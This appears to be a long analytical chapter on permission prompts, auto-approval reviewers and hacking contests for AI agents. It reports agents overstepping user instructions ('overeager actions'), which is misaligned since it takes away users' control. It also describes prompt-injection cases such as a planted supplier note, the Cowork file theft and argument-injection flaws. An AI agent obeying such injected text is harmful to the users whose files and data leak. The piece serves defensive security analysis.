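Without reliable labels, an agent's software often can't tell whether a tool call serves the user or a stranger. Many products therefore show a permission prompt and let the user decide. Browser makers have relied on prompts and warnings for much longer and have measured how millions of people respond to them.

### Warnings about dangerous sites

When Chrome or Firefox suspects a site of spreading malware or stealing passwords, it covers the page with a warning that the user can click past. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) counted responses to 25.4 million browser warnings during ordinary use and found that users heeded most malware and phishing warnings, although many security specialists had believed that nearly everyone clicked past them. Firefox users clicked past 7.2% of malware warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings, while Chrome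 users clicked past 23.2% and 18.0%, respectively.

Certificate warnings were less effective. A browser shows one when it can't confirm that it has reached the real site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has made a configuration mistake. Chrome users clicked past 70.2% of 16.7 million warnings, and Firefox users clicked past 33.0% of about 11,000.

Part of that gap may exist because Firefox stopped warning users about a site once they had accepted it, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. That person would click past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome's users may also have paid less attention to the warnings because they saw them more often.

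Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They removed the technical terms, made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the way forward behind a link marked "Advanced". After the new version came out, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. The design had steered users to safety, but 7,537 survey responses showed that people still mostly didn't understand the threat.

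Highlighting the safe choice works for certificate warnings because the cautious answer is always to leave the site. No single answer is always right for an agent's permission prompts. If a designer highlighted "Deny", a user who always chose it would prevent the agent from doing its work.

### Requests that most people ignore

Web sites also ask for permission to send notifications, and these requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts in March 2020. In *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues studied over 800 million responses from more than 300 million copies of the browser. Users granted 10% of the requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android.

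Desktop users could ignore a website's permission prompt and keep reading. Google's *Permissions request chip* reports that Windows users ignored 47% of notification prompts and dismissed another 36%. On Android, people had to answer before they could use the page. The average Android user both granted and refused a larger share of requests than the average desktop user, probably in part because the prompt forced a decision. An agent's prompt usually forces one too, since the task stops until the user answers. The user also wants the task finished, which gives them a reason to say yes that a visitor to a recipe site doesn't have.

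Google tried replacing the notification prompt with a small crossed-out bell. In an early desktop test, this cut grants by 79%, which meant many people would have missed notifications they wanted. Google therefore used the bell only on sites whose requests people refused unusually often, and for users who had refused three requests in a row. In a test with more than 40 million users, this selective version reduced unnecessary responses by up to 30% and grants by less than 5%.

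Google later replaced the three-refusals rule with a small model that runs on the user's computer and predicts whether they will refuse a prompt. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it on more than 20 million requests. Chrome used the model for 43% of notification prompts and quieted nearly all of those. In a survey of 13,100 users, 84% found the quieting at least moderately helpful.

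Some mistakes by Chrome's model are tolerable because it only automates refusals. If it wrongly quiets a request, the user misses some notifications but can still click the bell icon to allow them. Automatically approving an agent's actions is riskier because a mistake can let the agent delete a file or send it to a stranger.

Browsers have also made some permissions expire sooner. Bruaroey (2025), in *One-time permissions are here to stay!*, notes that Chrome, Firefox and Safari all now offer camera and microphone permissions that end when the user closes the page. In Firefox and Safari, this is the default. Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* explains that people often aren't ready to make a lasting decision when a site first requests access.

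### Permission through the act itself

A browser can sometimes do without a permission prompt. Chrome's file picker, for example, treats the user's choice of a file as permission to upload that file and nothing else. The user can't approve by reflex, because they have to find the file they mean.

Browser makers are trying to extend this idea to cameras and microphones. Microsoft's *Page Embedded Permission Control* explains that a page's code can trigger an ordinary prompt without the browser having strong evidence that the user wants it. A new kind of button in the page lets the user start the request instead. Google's *Rethink web permissions* reports that camera and microphone errors on Zoom fell by 46.9% after Zoom added the button, although Zoom only compared results before and after the change.

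Choosing a folder for an agent is also a deliberate act, but it covers every file in the folder, including ones the user has forgotten and ones added later. For the mortgage application, a user could give the agent only the tax return through a file picker. If they choose the downloads folder instead, the agent also gets the dishonest broker's brochure and everything else in the folder. In PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, the malicious file and the stolen files were in the same folder. If the user had picked files one at a time, the agent could have uploaded only those.

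A folder is also harder to guard because it can contain links that lead elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic warns developers to work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may follow it. But picking files individually is impractical when a user wants an agent to tidy 400 downloads. A user can limit the damage by making a new folder for each task and copying in only what the agent needs. This works well for a mortgage application, but poorly for files the user hasn't sorted yet.

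### What does a 93% approval rate show?

Claude Code's early users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Similarly, Chrome's low grant rate for notifications doesn't show that web users are vigilant, since they may just not want notifications.

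Other figures from Claude Code suggest its users do pay attention to some things. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, though they may just prefer a different approach. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works only if they recognise trouble in time to stop it.

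To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many, but people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest.

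The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a similar problem with laboratory studies of browser warnings, including one where over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Anthropic also published its result to support a decision to replace most prompts. People protecting their own files would probably do better than 13.6%, but prompts would be a strong defence only if they did several times better.

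Many developers also say they approve agents' requests without checking them closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code won't show them whether the agent opened a password file while writing it.

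Many users also make their approvals permanent. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered programs that can run any code, so they amounted to approving almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Sandboxing is a better way to reduce the number of prompts. When Anthropic let commands run freely inside Claude Code's sandbox, prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic hasn't reported whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, but each is more likely to concern something outside the sandbox.

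### Prompts for people who can't read commands

Even a careful user may learn little from a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't contain enough information. Prompts typically showed the command but not its effect on the files. If a command runs a script, even a programmer can't judge it without opening the script.

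*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed nearly all the necessary ones.

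They also distinguished between the actions. Of those 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Still, 12 let it read recent bank transactions that the task didn't require.

Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked a smaller share of the excess actions than people asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The group had only 35 members, and Yan assigned some of them without randomisation, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result makes it hard to argue that writing their own policies would be enough to keep home users safe. Participants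 reported feeling equally in control under every design, including the one that protected them least.

Even a clear permission prompt can hide a danger that comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent put the full invoices in the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

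Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers a mixture of safe and unsafe requests, with four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
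| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the log and the combined statement could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to look closely. A person who meets one bad request in several hundred would probably miss more. At 33 seconds each, reading 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour.

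For someone who doesn't understand commands, a prompt is most useful if it is rare, describes the result in ordinary words and repeats what the user asked for. Even with prompts like this, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so home users also need limits that still apply when they approve an unsafe request.

### Chrome's confirmations

The agent in Chrome asks for permission only at a few important moments. According to Parker, it asks before opening a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical information. It also asks before signing in with a password saved in Google's password manager, which the model can't read directly. Before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, it tries to pause and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

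The fixed list works every time, but only for the sites on it. The pause before other actions depends partly on a model classifying them as important, and Parker says Google is still working on the cases the model gets wrong.

These prompts suit home users better than Claude Code's do, because most people know what it means to pay a shop. Pressing the final button itself gives permission, much as choosing a file does in a file picker. But the user sees only the end of the process. If the agent changed the delivery address on a grocery order ten minutes earlier, someone checking the total might pay without noticing, just as Hossain's volunteers approved reports with the wrong contents. Chrome also lets the user take over at any time and displays a log of the agent's steps, which helps users who read it.

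### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic has largely stopped asking users to approve actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start in auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks most actions other than reading files and editing the project. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the results of tool calls, which might contain a stranger's instructions. A quick check flags suspicious actions, which the reviewer then examines more carefully. If it blocks one, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in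 a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In tests, auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions in 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a set of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, which might have led users to switch it off.

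The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, far more than the testers did. It allowed only 6 commands that a tester had refused. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with the permission checks switched off.

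When a reviewer refers questionable actions to the user, the protection depends on the user's decision. In Yan's study, a model first screened each action for a third group of participants. It flagged all seven excess actions, but the participants still approved 46% of them.

With a miss rate of 17% per action, the chance that at least one violation gets through grows with each attempt. Suppose an agent oversteps ten times over several months, and the reviewer has an 83% chance of catching each attempt. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.83^10, or about 16%, so there is about an 84% chance that at least one gets through. The estimate is rough because the 17% rate comes from only nine misses in 52 actions.

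The misses probably aren't independent, though. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A single ambiguous request could therefore lead the reviewer to wrongly approve several actions in a row. An agent could take "sort out my files", for example, as permission to delete almost anything. If all ten actions depended on the same misreading, the chance of any getting through would fall to 17%, but whenever one got through, all ten would.

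## Which hacking contests and bounties carry over to agents?

Anthropic evaluated its reviewing model with its own tests and with testers it hired. Outsiders also test browsers, and have been breaking into them for prize money at public contests since 2007. The best-known of these contests added a category for coding agents in 2026.

### How Pwn2Own works

The contest's name, Pwn2Own, comes from hacker slang for taking control of something, and the prizes at the first one included the laptop that the winner had broken into. The Zero Day Initiative, a branch of the security company Trend Micro that buys information about unpublished flaws, now runs the contest. Contestants prepare an attack, register for a target, and then get a limited time on stage to make the attack work.

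The target has to be up to date. Childs (2026), the Initiative's head of threat awareness, promised in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that the phones at that event would have every available update installed. A contestant can therefore lose weeks of work if the maker fixes the flaw they planned to use shortly before the contest.

At Pwn2Own, a random draw sets the order of attempts, and prizes fall in later rounds. Childs (2026) concedes in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that a team with an unlucky draw can earn less for fantastic research. In Berlin in May 2026, the first team to break the coding agent Cursor earned $30,000 and the second $15,000. If someone has already reported the flaw, the organisers call the result a "collision" and reduce the prize.

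Each contestant must also explain the attack in writing, and the organisers pass this explanation privately to the product's maker. The maker then has 90 days to release a fix before the Initiative publishes the flaw (Muncaster, 2026, *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*). The secrecy protects users who don't have a fix yet, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Trend Micro also benefits, because it can protect its own customers early. It says their head start averages 115 days (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*).

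Browsers were the main attraction at hacking contests for years. Chrome was not broken in 2009, 2010 or 2011, but this was weak evidence for its sandbox because hardly anyone had tried to break it at the contests. In 2012 a team from the French company Vupen broke it on the first day. The organisers have since added a smaller prize for taking over the renderer without escaping the sandbox, and in 2026 they raised it to as much as $75,000.

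### Flags that stay up all year

Google runs two programmes that work more like standing challenges. In kernelCTF, attackers target servers that Google keeps running with particular versions of the Linux kernel, and in v8CTF they target V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which attackers prove they got in by reading secret text, the flag, stored on the target. When Google launched v8CTF in October 2023, it offered $10,000 for a valid exploit.

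Both programmes accept attacks that use flaws somebody else has already found. Google wants to learn how hard it is to turn a flaw into a working attack, and it can learn that from a known flaw as well as from a new one. Some kernelCTF servers also run experimental defences, so when someone captures a flag, Google's engineers learn which defences failed.

A standing capture-the-flag target inside the current version of the product would suit the virtual machines that confine some agents. Accomplish AI's attack on Cowork relied on a Linux flaw that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but the fix hadn't reached Cowork's users. Pwn2Own would probably have treated such an entry as a collision with a known bug. A standing target would have exposed the delay in shipping the fix.

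### Browsers and coding agents in Berlin

At the three-day Berlin contest, researchers attacked web browsers and coding agents in separate categories. The table counts every entry from the daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026).

| Target | Entries | Full wins | Collisions | Failures | Withdrawals | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, with sandbox escape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $175,000 |
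| Firefox, renderer only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $0 |
| Safari, renderer only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| **All browsers** | **6** | **1** | **0** | **2** | **3** | **$175,000** |
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $90,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $10,000 |
| **All coding agents** | **11** | **5** | **5** | **1** | **0** | **$205,000** |

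In the one successful browser attack, Orange Tsai of the security firm DEVCORE chained four logic bugs to escape the sandbox of Microsoft Edge, which is built on Chromium. A logic bug is a mistake in a program's rules rather than in how it handles memory, so rewriting the code in Rust wouldn't have removed these four.

Compass Security was the first team to break Codex, winning $40,000 with a single flaw. The organisers classified it as a failure to neutralise special characters that a program can take as commands. Childs reported that on the last day Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs got Codex to open many calculator windows, the traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run any program.

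The Edge attack needed four flaws and the Codex attack needed one, which is a telling difference. An attacker who starts from a web page has to get through several boundaries that Chromium's engineers built. A coding agent already starts programs on the user's computer, so one mistake in how it does so may be enough. The prizes, about $44,000 per flaw for Edge and $40,000 for Codex, are less informative because the organisers set them before they knew how many flaws anyone would need.

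Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) is an account by a researcher who took part in the private disclosures. He found that the flaws in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor were similar and had similar sources. The agents rely on common developer tools that have gained many functions over the years, some of which are now liabilities. The agents also ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge.

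### Why the tallies are not failure rates

Ten of the eleven attacks on coding agents worked on stage, compared with one of the six browser entries, or one of three excluding withdrawals. These results don't show that coding agents fail 91% of the time.

But people register for Pwn2Own because they think they have a working attack. Researchers who looked for a flaw in Codex and found nothing didn't enter, so they don't appear in the table. The organisers also had to choose among a record number of submissions. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reported that the contest had run out of slots for the first time in its 19 years.

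The withdrawals are hard to interpret. Three of the six browser entries never went ahead, and Trend Micro declined to guess why so many contestants in all categories had pulled out. The withdrawal of two Firefox teams would be a good sign for Firefox if Mozilla had just fixed the flaws they were relying on, but a bad sign if the teams had found a better buyer.

A failed attempt shows only that the attack didn't work in the time allowed. Childs reports that Nguyen Thanh Dat of Viettel Cyber Security broke Claude Code on the first day and failed against Firefox on the second. This is the closest the results come to comparing targets with the same attacker, but it involves only one person, who used a different attack on each.

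Counting only full wins can also mislead, because it leaves out collisions, which are successful attacks that use a flaw somebody had already reported. All four attacks on Claude Code and Claude Desktop succeeded, but all were collisions, so a count of full wins would give Anthropic's products a perfect record. The earlier reports didn't make Claude Code any safer to use that week. The collisions may, however, be a sign that many people had been searching Claude Code for flaws, which is good for its users in the long run.

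The results also leave out how much work each attack took. Browser prizes attract specialists who may spend months on one exploit chain, while coding agents are newer targets with smaller prizes. Hours of skilled work per successful attack would be a much better measure of how hard a product is to break, if contestants recorded their hours honestly and included time spent on failed searches.

### Ireland's stricter entry rules

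After the overload in Berlin, Childs announced new limits for the next contest, in Ireland in October. Contestants had to have earned at least $15,000 in total from the Initiative, though the organisers could accept up to ten newcomers. Registration would close at 80 entries. The organisers received more than 60, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026).

Only one entry on the first day targeted a coding agent. Ikotas Labs broke Codex again and won $40,000, according to *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database и Philips Hue* (Antipov, 2026). The entry used a single flaw, an "argument injection", in which an attacker's text is passed to a command as an option and changes what the command does. The flaw resembles the unchecked command options that Pillar Security had reported in July.

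By the end of the contest, the Initiative had paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days, compared with 47 in Berlin. The total covers phones, printers, smart lights and many other products, so it can't be used to judge whether agents had improved since May. The repeat win over Codex is more useful because it shows that teams could still find new flaws in it. Three teams had beaten Codex with new flaws in Berlin, and one of them did so again with another five months later.

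The new limits will make later contests harder to compare with Berlin. Experienced teams should fail less often on stage, which would raise the success rate even if the products had become safer.

### What the rules leave out

An entry in the coding-agent category has to begin with something the contestant controls, such as a web page, a code repository or a media file, and reach the agent through a common use of the agent. These requirements sensibly adapt the browser rule, under which the victim only has to visit a page. They exclude attacks like Armadin's on Cowork, which needed code already running on the user's computer.

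Childs also says contestants can't win with misleading displays, unless these concern permission prompts. Flaws that require an unsafe mode or a mode without permission checks don't count either. Jailbreaks, which talk a model out of its safety training, are also excluded, as is any other output that doesn't cross a security boundary.

Judges need rules like these. They can see a calculator open and agree that a web page shouldn't have been able to open it. If a model only writes something it was trained not to write, the computer is as safe as before.

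But the dishonest broker's brochure might not qualify either. In that example, the agent uses a tool the user gave it to email a tax return to an address it is allowed to write to, so a judge could reasonably find that the attack crossed no boundary. PromptArmor's theft of files from Cowork would be harder to rule on, because the upload went to an approved address but into a stranger's account.

The contest's ban on modes without permission checks is fair, because nobody needs a zero-day to attack an agent with no limits. But a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the checks off, so the contest can't measure the risk to those users. It also can't measure accidents, such as the loss of Baude's syllabus, because they involve no attacker. The category covers only coding agents, so an agent that shops in a browser or tidies a downloads folder would need its own category.

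The Berlin rules included one prize for a broader kind of harm. Contestants who broke a Microsoft Office program could earn another $50,000 by making Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data or carry out actions. The published results list no attempts at this, but the prize shows that a contest can pay people to demonstrate how an assistant can be misused.

Organisers could make such an attack easier to judge by planting a flag, such as a fake tax return in a folder. They would give the agent an ordinary task in that folder and let contestants supply one of the other files. Anyone who obtained the text of the tax return would win, whether they had escaped the sandbox or persuaded the agent to send an email, so the judges wouldn't have to settle what counts as a boundary.

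### Counting attempts

Gray Swan, the testing company behind the benchmark that Anthropic cites, ran a different kind of contest in March and April 2025, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, they tried to make the agent break a policy it had been given, for example by giving out private data or making a forbidden payment. They attacked with text and didn't have to find a mistake in anyone's code.

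Contestants submitted about 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them (a little over 3%) succeeded. Nearly every agent broke most of its policies within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

Gray Swan recorded failed attempts, so its results can be used to calculate a success rate, unlike Pwn2Own's. The 3% rate still isn't the chance that a stranger's email will take over someone's agent. Participants could submit many small variations on an idea that had just worked, or spend a whole evening on one difficult scenario, and both affect the average. They also competed for prizes, which influenced where they spent their time.

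If a contest had recorded only whether anyone could break each agent, the result would have been almost the same for all 22. That measure works for a sandbox, which is supposed to be impossible to break, but for a model it is more useful to count how many attempts a break takes.

Gray Swan then collected strong attacks from the contest into its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Developers can run the same attacks on each new model, which makes the comparison fairer than a fresh contest would. But they can also train a model to resist those attacks without making it much better at resisting new ones, so a test in which the attacker can adapt is more demanding.

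### A hundred tries at Claude

On this benchmark, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). The measured rate is well below that, even though attackers who learn from their failures should do better than independent attempts would.

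Rounding could explain the whole gap. A true rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1%, and it would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

Some scenarios may also be much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has no chance in 14 out of 15 scenarios and a 1.5% chance per attempt in the other one. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 78% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 5.2% of all scenarios. Any such variation in difficulty lowers the overall success rate after repeated attempts, because many of the extra attempts go to scenarios where the attacker can't succeed or already has.

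The attempts may also be too similar. A model that has learned to recognise a trick may resist fifty rewordings of it, so the fifty count for little more than one attempt. Or the two figures may come from different sets of attacks, in which case they aren't comparable.

The risk from a persistent attacker depends on which explanation is right. If each attempt had an independent 0.06% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. If attacks could never succeed in 14 of 15 scenarios, the attacker's chance would stay below 6.7%, however many attempts they made. Both explanations fit the published numbers. Anthropic could show which fits better by publishing results for each scenario or for a longer run of attempts.

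An attacker can also spread those attempts across many people, without knowing in advance whose agents will obey. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious web page and each had a 0.1% chance of obeying it, ten would obey on average.

Pwn2Own rewards attacks that work nearly every time, and these tend to exploit ordinary code. A team that can get a program to run whenever the agent opens a folder has a good entry. An attack that depends on a model's one-in-a-thousand lapse would almost certainly run out of time, though it may be the more practical way to rob people at scale.

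A single demonstration is therefore useful for testing an agent's sandbox, while a success rate is better suited to testing its model. Once someone demonstrates a reliable way out of a sandbox, its users need a fix, and further trials add little. One successful attack on a model is much less informative, because nearly every model can eventually be made to fail. A success rate can show whether a new version resists attacks better than the last, but only the attacks in the test, and a low average can hide a scenario in which the model fails most of the time.

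Many real attacks on agents work only if the model acts on hidden text and the software then allows the action. A contest could test both together by running each entry a hundred times on the complete product and publishing the number of successes, along with the model's version and the settings.

### Bounties and the flood of reports

Google pays up to $20,000 to outside researchers who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent, as Parker announced in December 2025. That is far below the $250,000 maximum for escaping Chrome's sandbox. Google may consider a breach of the agent less harmful, or it may expect quite a few reports while the product is young.

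To assess the model's behaviour, Google relies more on continuously measuring how often attacks succeed. An automated system builds malicious web sites to mislead the agent, using attacks written by security researchers and variations that language models generate from them. The tests prioritise attacks in text that can reach many people, such as social media posts and adverts, and attacks that cause lasting harm, such as payments and stolen passwords. Engineers check the success rate when they change something, so they can see at once whether the agent has become easier to fool. Parker gives no figures, so outsiders can't compare Chrome's agent with anyone else's.

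Other programmes divide the work in a similar way. Google's bounty for its AI products, launched in October 2025, covers attacks that make an assistant change a victim's account or data, but not jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of dangerous questions. One demonstration of such a method is meaningful because a lucky answer to a single question wouldn't qualify.

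All such programmes need people to read the reports, and AI has made reports very easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced in January 2026 that they were ending their bounty after receiving too many worthless AI-written submissions. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google had suspended its open-source bounty because of AI vulnerability reports.

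Every Pwn2Own team that Trend Micro's researcher asked had used a language model at some stage. Nearly all had used one for the written explanation, and many had used a coding agent to look for flaws, with a high rate of false alarms. A false alarm does more harm in an ordinary bounty programme, where the maker's engineers can lose an afternoon to it, than on stage, where it embarrasses only the contestant.

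Flags are even easier to check than stage demonstrations, because a contestant who submits the right text must have got in somehow, and a computer can compare the text instantly. That makes the v8CTF format attractive for agents now that anyone can generate plausible reports. The format wouldn't reduce the number of genuine flaws waiting for a fix, and an attack that works only sometimes would need many runs, each of which costs money.

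### Does a fix last?

After Anthropic fixed the flaws in Claude Code that let a stranger's project act too early, rewording the malicious settings did not help an attacker. Engineers can write a test for the old attack and run it before every release.

A patch like this can still fail if people haven't installed it, a later change undoes it, or a similar mistake remains elsewhere in the code. The return of Ikotas Labs in October shows that fixing one flaw in Codex doesn't fix the next, but each patch does close a specific route of attack.

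Changes to a model have less definite effects. Google has trained Gemini on known attacks to make it resist them, which should make those attacks and some similar ones less likely to work, though nobody can list which other wordings the training covers. Anthropic's engineers write that training and similar measures affect what an agent tends to do but can't determine what it is able to do. The next model goes through its own training and may lose some of the resistance, which is one reason for Google to keep measuring it.

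A model that runs on the provider's servers is easier to update than a browser, because the provider can replace it for everyone on the same day and nobody has to restart anything. But replacing the model doesn't remove text that an attacker has already planted. Anthropic warns that an instruction saved in an agent's memory or in a project's files comes back each time the agent starts.

This makes the 90-day deadline awkward. Such a deadline makes sense if the maker can fix the flaw in that time, because publication then does little harm to anyone who has updated. But suppose a researcher reports an attack that works on a model 40% of the time, and after 90 days the maker has cut that to 2%. That is real progress, but publishing the attack would still give strangers a method that works once in every fifty tries, and another 90 days might only bring the rate down to 1%. Since attacks often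 carry over from one model to another, the researcher may also have to warn several companies that weren't part of the original report.
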